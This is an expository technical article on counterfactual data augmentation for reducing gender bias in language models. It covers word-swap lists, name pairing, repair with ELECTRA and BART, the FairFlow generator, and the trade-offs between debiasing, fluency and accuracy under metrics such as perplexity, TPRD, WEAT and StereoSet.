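# Counterfactual data augmentation against gender bias: the trade-off between debiasing, fluency and accuracy

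## Counterfactual augmentation and the quantities it trades against each other

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a way to reduce gender bias in a language model by changing its training text. The developer copies a text, changes the gender of the people in the copy, leaves the rest alone, and trains the model on the copy, usually alongside the original. For example, "She is a nurse" becomes "He is a nurse". The copy is called a counterfactual because it shows how the text would have read had the person been of another gender. The aim is for the model to stop linking gender with occupations, toxicity and other traits.

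Swapping gendered words can produce odd English, and training on it can make a model worse at English. A classifier that can no longer use gender as a clue can also make more mistakes at its task. More thorough swapping can make all of these problems worse. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in wide use in 2026: BERT (a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words), GPT-2 (a 2019 text generator from OpenAI), BART (a text-rewriting model) and Meta's Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of it concerns English and treats gender as binary.

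### How a balanced copy weakens a shortcut

In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) use the nurse pair to illustrate the idea that an ideal dataset would mention a profession equally often with each gender. Real datasets fall far short of this. In an earlier paper, *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) used 21,499 biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by profession. They sorted the professions into female-dominated and male-dominated classes and deliberately sampled the texts to exaggerate the skew. The female-dominated class had 8,286 women and 2,419 men, and the male-dominated class had 1,936 women and 8,858 men.

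A classifier that predicts the class of job from a biography could use only the words "she" and "he" and still be right 17,144 times out of 21,499, or 80% of the time. Because the pronoun lowers error so much, training leads the classifier to rely on it as well as on words that describe the work. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found that models' gender bias rose during training as their error fell, and that adding counterfactuals kept the rise small.

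Augmentation adds a counterfactual of every biography and leaves the job label unchanged. If every swap works, the female-dominated class then has 10,705 biographies of women and 10,705 of men, and the male-dominated class has 10,794 of each. Guessing the job from the pronoun is now right 50.2% of the time, no better than always naming the larger class, so the classifier has to use other evidence.

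Counterfactual augmentation weakens the gender shortcut but may not remove it. It swaps only the gendered words on a list, and such lists have gaps and produce errors. Writers also describe men and women differently in ways that remain after the pronouns are swapped. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) give the example of "football" and "business", which can become associated because both appear near masculine words. They found that swapping listed words alone did not remove such indirect associations, but that swapping first names as well reduced them.

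In the notation of Lu and colleagues, a dataset $D$ of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$ becomes

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

where $c$ is the swap. The answer $y$ stays put, since an unbiased model should treat both versions alike. A language model has no separate answer to keep fixed, because it learns to predict the words of the text themselves. This makes bad swaps more dangerous for it. A classifier that reads a clumsy counterfactual still sees the right label, whereas a language model learns to reproduce the clumsiness.

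### Origins and variants

The method dates from 2018 and was first used for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found that over 80% of the entities that gendered pronouns referred to in OntoNotes, the standard training corpus for the task, were male. They replaced names with neutral codes, made a copy of the corpus with male and female entities swapped, and trained on both. On their harder test sentences, a neural system had scored 27.2 points higher on F1, which combines precision and recall, when the right answer fitted an occupational stereotype than when it contradicted one. Augmentation, anonymised names and debiased word vectors together cut the gap to 2.1 points, while the score on OntoNotes fell from 67.2 to 66.5. A few months later Lu and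 colleagues, who had independently developed a closely related technique, named it counterfactual data augmentation and extended it to language modelling.

Both groups kept the original texts and added the counterfactuals, an arrangement now known as two-sided augmentation. One-sided augmentation trains on the counterfactuals alone. Substitution swaps roughly half of the documents and leaves the other half as they were, so that the corpus keeps its size. Applied to the biographies above, and assuming perfect swaps, the three give very different data:

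| Training data | Female-dominated jobs (women / men) | Male-dominated jobs (women / men) | Success of guessing from gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 8,286 / 2,419 | 1,936 / 8,858 | 80% |
| Two-sided | 10,705 / 10,705 | 10,794 / 10,794 | 50% |
| One-sided | 2,419 / 8,286 | 8,858 / 1,936 | 80%, with the guess reversed |
| Substitution (expected) | about 5,350 / 5,350 | about 5,400 / 5,400 | about 50% |

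One-sided augmentation reverses the skew in the data, as the table shows, so it makes sense only as a corrective for a model already trained on the original text. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, used it this way, as an extra phase of training on publicly released models. It changed their bias measures more than two-sided augmentation did, but sometimes overcorrected, producing the opposite correlation between gender and profession. However, they trained the two-sided models from scratch, so the two conditions differed in training regime as well as data.

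Two-sided augmentation avoids the reversal but nearly doubles the training data, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists among its drawbacks. Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that duplication also makes the word statistics unnatural. Almost every word in a duplicated corpus occurs an even number of times, so hardly any word occurs exactly once, and there are far fewer distinct words than in natural text of the same length. They therefore proposed substitution, in which a coin flip decides whether each document is swapped (flipping for each sentence could change a person's gender halfway through). In their tests of word vectors, substitution scored better than duplication in 80% of the comparisons they counted, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. Tokpo and Calders (2023) remark that nobody had shown the unnatural statistics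 to be harmful, and that still seems a fair reading of the evidence.

### Four quantities

Discussions of "the trade-off" in debiasing often conflate four quantities. Debiasing strength is how far the trained model has stopped using gender where it should not. Fluency is a property of the generated counterfactuals, and a developer can measure it before training. Language ability is how well the trained model predicts ordinary text. Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on the model's intended task, such as sorting biographies by profession.

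Debiasing and fluency conflict because a more thorough swap changes more words, including some that should stay as they are. Lu and colleagues compared a naive swap, which exchanged every gendered word on their list, with a grammatical swap, which handled "her" correctly and left alone any word referring to a named person (so that Queen Elizabeth did not become King Elizabeth). In a small language model, the naive swap cut bias by 85% and the grammatical swap by 46%. Some of that difference arises because they also used the naive swap to build the bias test, but exempting a sentence to keep it sensible does leave its gender associations in place.

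Training on less fluent counterfactuals can also damage a model's language ability. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between the swapped corpus and the model's original training text. Fine-tuning on the swapped corpus shifts the model's statistics for short word sequences away from those of natural text. On this account, even a grammatical counterfactual can do harm if it is unlike what people write. However, cruder swaps do not always do more damage. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the cruder swap harmed the model's predictions slightly less than the careful one did, a difference they attributed to chance in a small dataset.

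Counterfactual augmentation can lower task accuracy even when the augmented text is fluent. If the test data have the same gender skew as the training data, a model that can no longer use gender as a shortcut scores lower. The size of the drop depends on how much other evidence the text contains. For example, when a biography mentions wards and patients, the pronoun adds little information about the person's occupation. In one of Lu and colleagues' coreference systems, bias fell by 66% while F1 went from 67.2 to 67.4, although they had reasoned that altering the training data must reduce performance on unaltered test data.

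A model can also get worse at predicting text without losing accuracy on tasks. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) trained GPT-2 further on counterfactually augmented Wikipedia text. It became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity (defined below) rose from 30.2 to 35.3. But after fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, its average score was 74.2, compared with 73.0 without the extra training. They conjecture that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task requires. A drop in language ability is therefore a poor predictor of a drop in accuracy, at least for small models that are later fine-tuned.

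### Measuring the text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60. Researchers take lower values as more fluent.

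Perplexity is used for two purposes that are easy to confuse when reading a paper. One is to measure the fluency of counterfactuals, by keeping the language model fixed and varying the text. Tokpo and Calders did this in 2023 with a compressed version of GPT-2. The original biographies scored 56.6, and word-swapped versions scored between 59.8 and 72.8. The other purpose is to measure the language ability of a debiased model, by keeping the text fixed and varying the model, as Meade and colleagues did with a sample of Wikipedia articles. Because BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, they computed a "pseudo-perplexity" for it, based on predicting each token from all the others. Low perplexity does not guarantee that a counterfactual is faithful to the original. On Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments full of typing errors, the original comments scored 100.8 and counterfactuals generated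 by Tokpo and Calders's model scored 92.8.

Fluency is worthless if the gender has not changed, and transfer accuracy checks for that. A separate classifier reads each counterfactual $\tilde{x}_i$ and gives the probability that it still has the original gender $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{Transfer\ accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(g_i \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

A value of 100% means that the classifier assigns every text to the new gender. The score also reflects the classifier's own errors. Unaltered texts should score 0%, and they did on biographies, which Tokpo and Calders used to train their classifier, but unaltered Jigsaw comments scored 21.3%. If the classifier mislabels swapped comments about as often, even a perfect swap would score only about 79% on Jigsaw, close to the 76.3% that their best method achieved.

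### Measuring bias in decisions

Researchers distinguish measures of extrinsic bias, which shows up in a model's decisions on a task, from measures of intrinsic bias, which lies in the model's representations or word probabilities before anyone has given it a task.

The main extrinsic measures here are the true positive rate difference (TPRD) and the false positive rate difference (FPRD). Write $y$ for the correct answer, $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, and $A$ for gender, with values $a$ and $a'$:

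$$\mathrm{TPRD} = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, A=a')$$

$$\mathrm{FPRD} = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, A=a) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, A=a')$$

Zero means equal treatment in both cases, and many papers report only the size of the gap.

A hypothetical classifier picks out surgeons from 900 biographies. It finds 30 of the 50 women surgeons and 170 of the 200 men surgeons. The true positive rates are 0.60 and 0.85, so TPRD is −0.25, and the classifier is much more likely to miss a surgeon who is a woman. Among the people who are not surgeons, it wrongly picks 8 of 400 women and 15 of 250 men, which gives false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.06 and an FPRD of −0.04. Overall accuracy is 827 out of 900, or 92%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice these differences.

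The gap can close in two ways. If the classifier improves on women until it finds 85% of them too, TPRD reaches zero and accuracy rises a little. If it gets worse at recognising men and finds only 120 of the 200, TPRD also reaches zero, but accuracy falls to 86%. Only the accuracy figure shows whether the gap closed because the classifier improved on women or because it got worse on men.

### Measuring bias inside the model

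The word embedding association test (WEAT) works on word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Words that appear in similar contexts have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity. Let $A$ be a set of female words ("her", "sister") and $B$ a set of male ones. The association of a word $w$ with the female side is

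$$u(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

With $X$ a set of jobs stereotyped as female ("nurse", "secretary") and $Y$ a set stereotyped as male ("engineer", "pilot"), the test statistic is the sum of $u$ over $X$ minus the sum over $Y$. Most papers also report an effect size, which does not depend on how long the lists are:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}u(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}u(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}u(w)}$$

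A positive $d$ indicates the stereotype and a negative $d$ its reverse, so the target is zero, though tables often carry an arrow suggesting that lower is better. In Tokpo and Calders's 2023 results, the effect size was 0.309 for the original biographies, 0.084 for word swapping with names, and −0.108 for their own model. Their model's score is the lowest, but it is slightly further from zero than word swapping's. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that WEAT, as a statistical test, can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that none does.

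Intrinsic and extrinsic measures can give different results. Webster and colleagues had BERT complete sentences such as "The poetess likes to …" and counted the completions that depended significantly on gender. Two-sided augmentation reduced the average count per sentence pattern from 1.0 to 0.1. On Bias in Bios, they measured how steeply the gap in true positive rates varied with the share of women in a profession. That slope did not improve, going from 0.29 to 0.32, though they warn of labelling errors in the dataset. A model that scores well on an intrinsic measure may therefore still make biased decisions. Extrinsic scores are also limited because, as Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) observe in *StereoSet*, they mix the bias of the pretrained model with the bias of the data used to fine-tune it.

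### StereoSet and the model that answers at random

Nadeem and colleagues built the StereoSet test to measure intrinsic bias and language ability together. It has 16,995 items written by American crowdworkers, about 2,000 of them on gender. Each item offers three ways to complete a text. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless).

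The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and 50 is balanced. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage on which it gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the meaningless one, and 100 is best. The idealised context association test score (ICAT) combines them:

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

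An ideal model has an LMS of 100, an SS of 50 and an ICAT of 100. A model that always picks the stereotype has an ICAT of 0, whatever its LMS.

A model that chooses at random picks "soft" over "determined" half the time, which gives it a perfect SS of 50. It also picks "fish" over "determined" half the time, so its LMS is 50 and it is useless as a language model. Meade and colleagues conclude that a debiasing method can improve a model's stereotype score by making the model worse. Even a competent model with an SS of 50 may be biased, since strong stereotypes on half the items and equally strong anti-stereotypes on the other half would average to 50.

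One published result is close to the coin-tosser's. Parihar and colleagues compare several ways of debiasing BERT, including iterative nullspace projection, which removes from a model's representations the information that a simple classifier could use to predict gender. It has the best stereotype score in their table, 49.16, but an LMS of only 50.25. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model ranked least biased no longer works as a language model. They may be specific to one implementation, because Meade and colleagues applied the same method to BERT and obtained a stereotype score of 57.25 and an LMS of 80.63.

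ICAT was designed to catch such cases, and it does so for augmentation as well. In experiments by Parihar and colleagues, ordinary CDA improved BERT's SS from 59.95 to 58.55 but lowered its LMS from 79.87 to 68.41, so ICAT fell from 63.96 to 56.71. Combining the two scores loses information, though. A model with a perfect LMS that picks the stereotype three times out of four has an ICAT of 100 × 25 / 50 = 50, the same as the coin-tosser. Papers also define LMS differently. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) computes it from a single choice among all three options, so a model choosing at random avoids the meaningless one two times in three and has an LMS of about 67. An LMS in the high sixties can therefore mean moderate damage under one definition and performance no better than chance under the other.

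## Making the training pairs: word swaps, their errors and how they are repaired

Developers usually make counterfactuals with a list of word pairs. A program replaces each listed word in a text with its partner. Developers can train the final model directly on the swapped texts, or use them to build training data for a generator, a model that learns to rewrite gender. The generator learns from parallel data, a set of pairs that each contain an original text and its counterfactual. It can in principle handle words that no list contains, but it needs many pairs, and these are scarce.

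### Word pairs and pronouns

Lu and colleagues' list had 124 pairs, such as "man" and "woman". A program that swaps these pairs must match whole words. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) describes a project that swaps gender in whole novels and notes that replacing the letters "man" wherever they occur turns "manor" into "womanor". The program must also change each word only once, or "man" becomes "woman" and then "man" again.

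Some English pronouns have two possible counterparts. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I like her" but to "his" in "her coat". A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word with its grammatical role, can usually distinguish the two uses. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example "her teacher was proud of her", which correctly becomes "his teacher was proud of him". In the other direction, "his" can become "her" or "hers". Draelos puts both options into the text and asks a large language model to pick the grammatical one. In one sentence of *The Great Gatsby*, the model still chose wrongly, producing "David put his arm through her abruptly" instead of "through hers".

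With enough work, a word list can be very accurate. Draelos refined one over six years. It has more than 930 entries because it includes every plural and possessive (a rule that adds "s" would produce "mans"). In *The Great Gatsby*, about 42 of 3,407 sentences (1.2%) needed correction, and some of those corrections were matters of taste. But Draelos also had to choose new names for the characters by hand, and the novel has over eighty named characters. Each book takes an estimated ten hours of human work, which is too much to repeat for every document in a training corpus.

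The choice of words to swap depends on the purpose of the swap. Draelos wants to reverse the whole social world of a novel, so gowns become coats and perfume becomes cologne. This would be a mistake for debiasing, because if every woman who buys perfume becomes a man who buys cologne, a model trained on the result still learns that perfume is for women. For this reason, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, do not swap words such as "pink" and "surgeon", whose link with gender is only statistical and is what the method is meant to break. The resulting text can read less naturally because it contradicts the usual associations, so some loss of fluency is a sign that the swap is working.

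Some pairs can add bias. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this preserves a male reading of "manager", which has become neutral. Other words, such as "breastfeed" and "uterus", have no partner. Swapping the words around them can produce a grammatical but false sentence, such as "The man is pregnant", an example from *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025).

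### Matching names

First names also signal gender, but swapping only listed nouns and pronouns leaves them unchanged. Lu and colleagues' grammatical swap avoids the resulting mismatches between names and pronouns by not swapping words that refer to named people, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can make bias worse. If a text introduces Tom and then says he is "a successful and powerful executive", the program does not change "he". Two-sided augmentation then puts the same sentence into the corpus twice, which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

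They solve this by swapping the names as well, using fixed pairs drawn from US Social Security records of first names. The two names in a pair must be similar in how strongly they indicate gender and in how common they are. If "John" were paired with "Taylor", which both men and women use, many swaps would leave the gender unclear. If the very common "James" were paired with the rare "Sybil", then "Sybil" would appear mostly in sentences originally about men and would become a masculine signal.

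To satisfy both requirements, Hall Maudslay and colleagues treat each name as a point with two coordinates, the number of people of its main gender who bear it and the number of the other gender. They then look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of men's names $p_i$ with women's names $q_j$ that makes the total distance as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{2500} \lVert p_i - q_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

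The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, solves this exactly, and they used it to pair the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender. Because "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, a named-entity recogniser (a program that finds the names in a text) first identifies which occurrences are names.

The name pairs made a large difference to word vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 words most biased before treatment and measured how cleanly they still split into a male and a female cluster afterwards. Substitution with names reduced this clustering by 58% on a corpus of news text and by 39% on Wikipedia. A rival method, which removes a "gender direction" from the vectors, achieved reductions of only 11% and 1% when given the same names, so the longer word list cannot be the whole explanation. Substitution with names only slightly lowered the vectors' correlation with human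 judgements of word similarity, from 0.385 to 0.380 on the news corpus. However, much of the gender information remained. On Wikipedia, a classifier trained on some of the biased words could still predict the original gender leaning of the others with 88.9% accuracy.

### Wrong senses and missing words

Tokpo and Calders applied this name-matching swap to Bias in Bios in 2023 and found two kinds of error. One arises when a listed word has several senses. In one biography, the swap changed "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Part-of-speech tags do not prevent this error, because "bachelor" is a noun in both senses. Draelos avoids some of these errors by checking capitalization, swapping "Count" but not "count", and "Miss" but not "miss". This leaves "I miss you terribly" unchanged but would wrongly swap "Count" in a sentence that began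 with "Count the apples".

The other kind of error occurs when a word is missing from the list. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list did not include "herself" and "himself", so "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python" became a sentence in which Anthony discovered "his" passion after teaching "herself". In another biography, the swap changed "he" to "she" but kept the name Mark. Tokpo and Calders attribute this to a gap in the name list, but "Mark" is a very common name and also an ordinary word, so the name recogniser may have missed it.

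These errors have different effects. "Spinster of Science" makes the English worse and loses a fact about the person's education, but the biography does change gender. A leftover "herself" also makes the English worse, and it leaves in one of the clues that the swap was supposed to remove. Some omissions do not look odd, as when the word swap returned unchanged a Jigsaw comment accusing "feminists" of denigrating the "truly feminine".

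### Languages with grammatical gender

In many languages, swapping single words makes almost every sentence that contains a swap ungrammatical. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) uses the Spanish example "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"). If "ingeniero" becomes "ingeniera", the article and both adjectives must change to agree with it, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Hebrew verbs also mark gender, so rules written for Spanish cannot simply be reused for Hebrew.

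Their method has four steps:

1. A parser analyses the sentence, recording which words depend on which, and reduces each word to its dictionary form.
2. The program changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model works out which other words must change to agree with it.
4. An inflection model writes those words in their new forms.

The third step is the new part. Write $m_i$ for the grammatical tag of word $i$, such as "feminine singular". The model gives each possible set of tags for a sentence of $n$ words a probability:

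$$P(m_1,\dots,m_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i \to j} \psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j)\,\phi_i(m_i)$$

The product runs over each word $i$ and the word $j$ it depends on, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\psi_{ij}$ is high when the two tags agree as their grammatical relation requires, for instance when an adjective modifying a feminine noun is also feminine. The factor $\phi_i$ equals some number $\alpha$ greater than 1 if word $i$ keeps its old tag, and 1 if it does not. The model therefore changes words only where the gain in agreement outweighs this preference for the old tags. With a very large $\alpha$, only the original noun would change.

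Zmigrod and colleagues had native speakers annotate 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences as a test. These are their results for the simpler (linear) version of the model, compared with a few hand-written agreement rules:

| Language and method | Precision of tag changes | Recall of tag changes | Word forms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, model | 92.7% | 74.0% | 89.5% |
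| Hebrew, rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, model | 87.1% | 62.4% | 86.8% |

The model's changes are usually correct, but it misses about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and well over a third in Hebrew. It does poorly on phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" ("an engineer and writer"), because two nouns joined by "and" need not have the same gender and the model has no information that these two describe the same person.

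Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models in four languages on Wikipedia text and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. Their four-step method reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Plain swapping reduced it in only some of the languages and could also damage the model's grammar. After training on plain swaps, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "El ingeniero bueno". On a scale where zero means no preference for grammatical phrases, the model's average score for this example was 3.25 with the original corpus, 0.25 with plain swaps and 4.05 with their method. The method did not preserve grammar in Hebrew, where its tagging was weakest.

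Another option is to avoid gender altogether. *GeNRe* (2025), for example, rewrites French in gender-neutral form using collective nouns. Because it doesn't swap genders, it does not produce counterfactuals in the sense used here.

### Detect, mask and refill

For English, Tokpo and Calders keep the word swap but repair its output before using it to train a generator. They use two existing language models for the repair. ELECTRA was trained to spot words that another model had substituted into a text, and BART was trained to fill gaps.

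The repair begins with the output of the dictionary swap. ELECTRA assigns every token $t_i$ in the text $T$ a probability of being genuine, and the program masks the token, meaning that it replaces it with a blank, if

$$P(t_i \mid T) < \theta$$

The 2023 version uses ELECTRA's default threshold, a probability of 50%. Language models often split a word into several tokens, so the program blanks out the whole word if ELECTRA flags any part of it. In "The men are duchesses", ELECTRA splits the last word into "duchess" and "es", and the program blanks out both. BART then uses the remaining text to fill each blank with something plausible. It can put several tokens into one blank, so the replacement may be longer than the original word.

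The rows below show one biography from Tokpo and Calders's samples, about a nurse with two degrees. They do not print the intermediate stage, so the third row shows what the procedure should produce there. The last row is the actual output of the generator they trained on repaired pairs.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Amy received her Bachelor of Science … and her Bachelor of Nursing |
| Word swap | Frank received his Spinster of Science … and his Spinster of Nursing |
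| Detection and masking | Frank received his ___ of Science … and his ___ of Nursing |
| Trained generator | Frank received his Bachelor of Science … and his Master of Nursing |

The repaired text no longer contains either "spinster", but it gives Frank a master's degree that Amy never earned. Such errors are likely because BART fills the blanks using only the masked counterfactual, without the original, and nothing in "his ___ of Nursing" indicates which degree it was. The change hardly matters for a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, but it is an error for a language model that learns facts from its training text, and no fluency measure will detect it.

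Other outputs of the 2023 generator show more drift. A boy who wanted "to create music himself" became a girl who wanted "to create music". In a comment about politics, "Conservatives" turned into "libertarians". "I couldn't read an article" became "I didn't even read an article". Some of these changes may come from the generator's training rather than from the repair, but the published samples do not show which.

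The repair may also undo correct swaps. ELECTRA flags words that are unlikely in their context, and a counterfactual that contradicts a stereotype is unlikely by design. If the swap correctly writes "he" in a sentence about a nurse, ELECTRA may flag the pronoun as a mistake, and BART may change it back to "she". This should be less likely in a long biography, where other masculine words support the pronoun, than in a short sentence. Tokpo and Calders's 2023 procedure ends with a gender filter that discards texts whose gender has not changed. The filter would remove a fully reversed swap, but the training data would then lose the kind of example that debiasing needs most. Neither of their papers reports how often this happens.

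Much larger models may have a similar weakness. In July 2026, Draelos asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. It changed the sex of a dog but not that of "a Finnish woman, who made my bed and cooked breakfast". Draelos suspects that a stereotype about who cooks breakfast caused the omission, which is plausible, though a single omission could also be a random slip.

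### FairFlow: growing the list from one pair

The repair still depends on a hand-compiled list. In FairFlow (2024), Tokpo and Calders try to produce the list automatically from a single pair of words, "she" and "he".

The first step is to find gendered words. Tokpo and Calders use BERT to turn every occurrence of "she" and "he" in a body of Wikipedia text into an embedding that reflects its context, and train a small neural network to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. They then run the network on the other words in the text and keep any word that it confidently assigns to either set in at least one context. Some neutral words get in, but they say this does no harm, because the next step finds no counterpart for those words.

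That next step uses an invertible network, a neural network $T$ whose calculation can be run backwards without losing information. Going forwards, it turns a word's embedding $z$ into a new list of numbers of the same length. Training pushes everything about gender into the first $k$ of these numbers, a block called $K$. To achieve this, Tokpo and Calders show the network pairs of embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$ of the same gender, with a loss that includes the term

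$$\frac{\lVert T(z_2)_K - \sigma\, T(z_1)_K \rVert^2}{1-\sigma^2}$$

This term is small when the two words have similar values in $K$, and $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how closely they must match. The pairs have gender in common but can differ in everything else, so gender ends up in $K$.

Changing a word's gender is then a matter of replacing one block of numbers. The method takes the transformed embedding of "actress", say, overwrites $K$ with its average value $\bar{K}_b$ for masculine words, keeps the remaining numbers, and runs the network backwards:

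$$z' = T^{-1}\big(\bar{K}_b,\; T(z)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The result should be close to the embedding of "actor". Each context in which a word occurs gives one such result, and the most frequent result goes on the list.

The finished list contains "heiress" and "heir", "sorority" and "fraternity", and "herself" and "himself", which the hand-made list lacked. Some other entries are poor, such as those that map "human" to "female" and Henry, Richard and Thomas all to Elizabeth. Tokpo and Calders therefore add name pairs from Hall Maudslay and colleagues, so the method still relies partly on outside word lists. The list also cannot include any word that BERT splits into several tokens.

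The remaining steps are familiar. The program swaps words using the new list and repairs the result with ELECTRA and BART. A second copy of BART then learns to turn the original text $X$ into the repaired counterfactual $Y$, one token at a time, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(y_t \mid Y_{<t}, X)$$

where $Y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before $y_t$. This trained model is the FairFlow generator.

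One of their examples compares the generator with a plain word swap. In the original, a woman named Christina won the title of Miss Earth and ranked among the "most beautiful girls of the world". The word swap turned her into a man who won Miss Earth and ranked among the "most beautiful boys". It also gave him two names, Joe and Gilbert, because the original spelled Christina in two ways. FairFlow produced "Mr Earth" and the "most handsome boys", and avoided inconsistent names by replacing the first mention of the name with "he".

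### What the repair gains and what the automatic list loses

Tokpo and Calders compared four methods on Bias in Bios, the Jigsaw comments and case descriptions from the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR). The task for the court cases is to predict whether the defendant was a Central or Eastern European state. They skewed the training data for the biographies and the comments so that gender predicted the answer, and left the court cases roughly balanced. FairFlowV1 uses Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list and FairFlowV2 the automatic one. Each cell below gives the figures for biographies, comments and court cases in that order.

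| Method | Perplexity | Transfer accuracy (%) | TPRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 41.0 / 69.7 / 32.9 | 0.0 / 16.0 / 36.1 | 0.133 / 0.120 / 0.000 |
| Word swap | 43.5 / 76.4 / 33.7 | 98.6 / 79.0 / 75.1 | 0.055 / 0.010 / 0.030 |
| Generator trained on unrepaired swaps | 47.6 / 83.8 / 39.9 | 98.7 / 78.5 / 71.1 | 0.051 / 0.025 / 0.010 |
| FairFlowV1 | 42.8 / 65.8 / 33.7 | 98.9 / 78.0 / 74.7 | 0.044 / 0.005 / 0.000 |
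| FairFlowV2 | 39.9 / 64.0 / 33.3 | 98.5 / 70.7 / 76.5 | 0.057 / 0.040 / 0.010 |

The generator trained on unrepaired swaps produces less fluent text than the swaps it was trained on. On the biographies, its perplexity is 47.59, against 43.51 for the plain word swap, and the pattern is the same on the other two datasets. Tokpo and Calders explain that a model trained on faulty text reproduces the faults. But that alone would make its output about as fluent as its training text, so the generator must also add errors of its own. In an ablation of their 2023 model, repaired pairs also gave better results than raw ones.

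FairFlowV1 differs from the unrepaired generator only in the repair, which lowers perplexity by 4.8 points on biographies, 18.0 on comments and 6.2 on court cases. Compared with the plain word swap, FairFlowV1's perplexity is only 0.7 points lower on biographies, 10.6 lower on comments and the same on court cases. On biographies and court cases, then, most of the repair's benefit offsets the perplexity added by training a generator. Tokpo and Calders do not report a score for repaired swaps without a generator, which would show whether the generator is worth using.

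On the Jigsaw comments, FairFlowV2 is the most fluent method but changes gender less often than the plain swap, with a transfer accuracy of 70.7% against 79.0%. The gender classifier again misreads some comments (unaltered ones score 16.0%), so the practical ceiling is probably about 84%. The plain swap comes close to that, while FairFlowV2 falls well short. FairFlowV1 scores 78.0%, so most of FairFlowV2's shortfall probably comes from the automatic list and not from the repair. Gendered words missing from the list stay unchanged, which helps perplexity. Some of FairFlowV2's fluency may therefore come from changing too little, but not all of it, because its text scores better than even the original comments.

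The remaining bias fits this explanation, since FairFlowV2 leaves a TPRD of 0.040 on the comments, compared with 0.010 for the plain swap and 0.005 for FairFlowV1. These differences are small, however. The test set has about 1,000 comments, with roughly 250 toxic comments for each gender, so a gap of 0.040 is about ten comments and a gap of 0.010 is two or three. Another training run could rank the three methods differently. The difference in transfer accuracy is firmer evidence that the automatic list misses gendered words in informal text. On the biographies, where gender mostly shows in pronouns and names, the two lists do almost equally well.

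The court cases had little bias to remove, as their original TPRD was already zero. The word swap raised it to 0.030, a gap of seven or eight cases that could easily be due to chance. The gender classifier is also unreliable on legal text, as it gives unaltered cases a transfer accuracy of 36.1%.

### Pairs written by people

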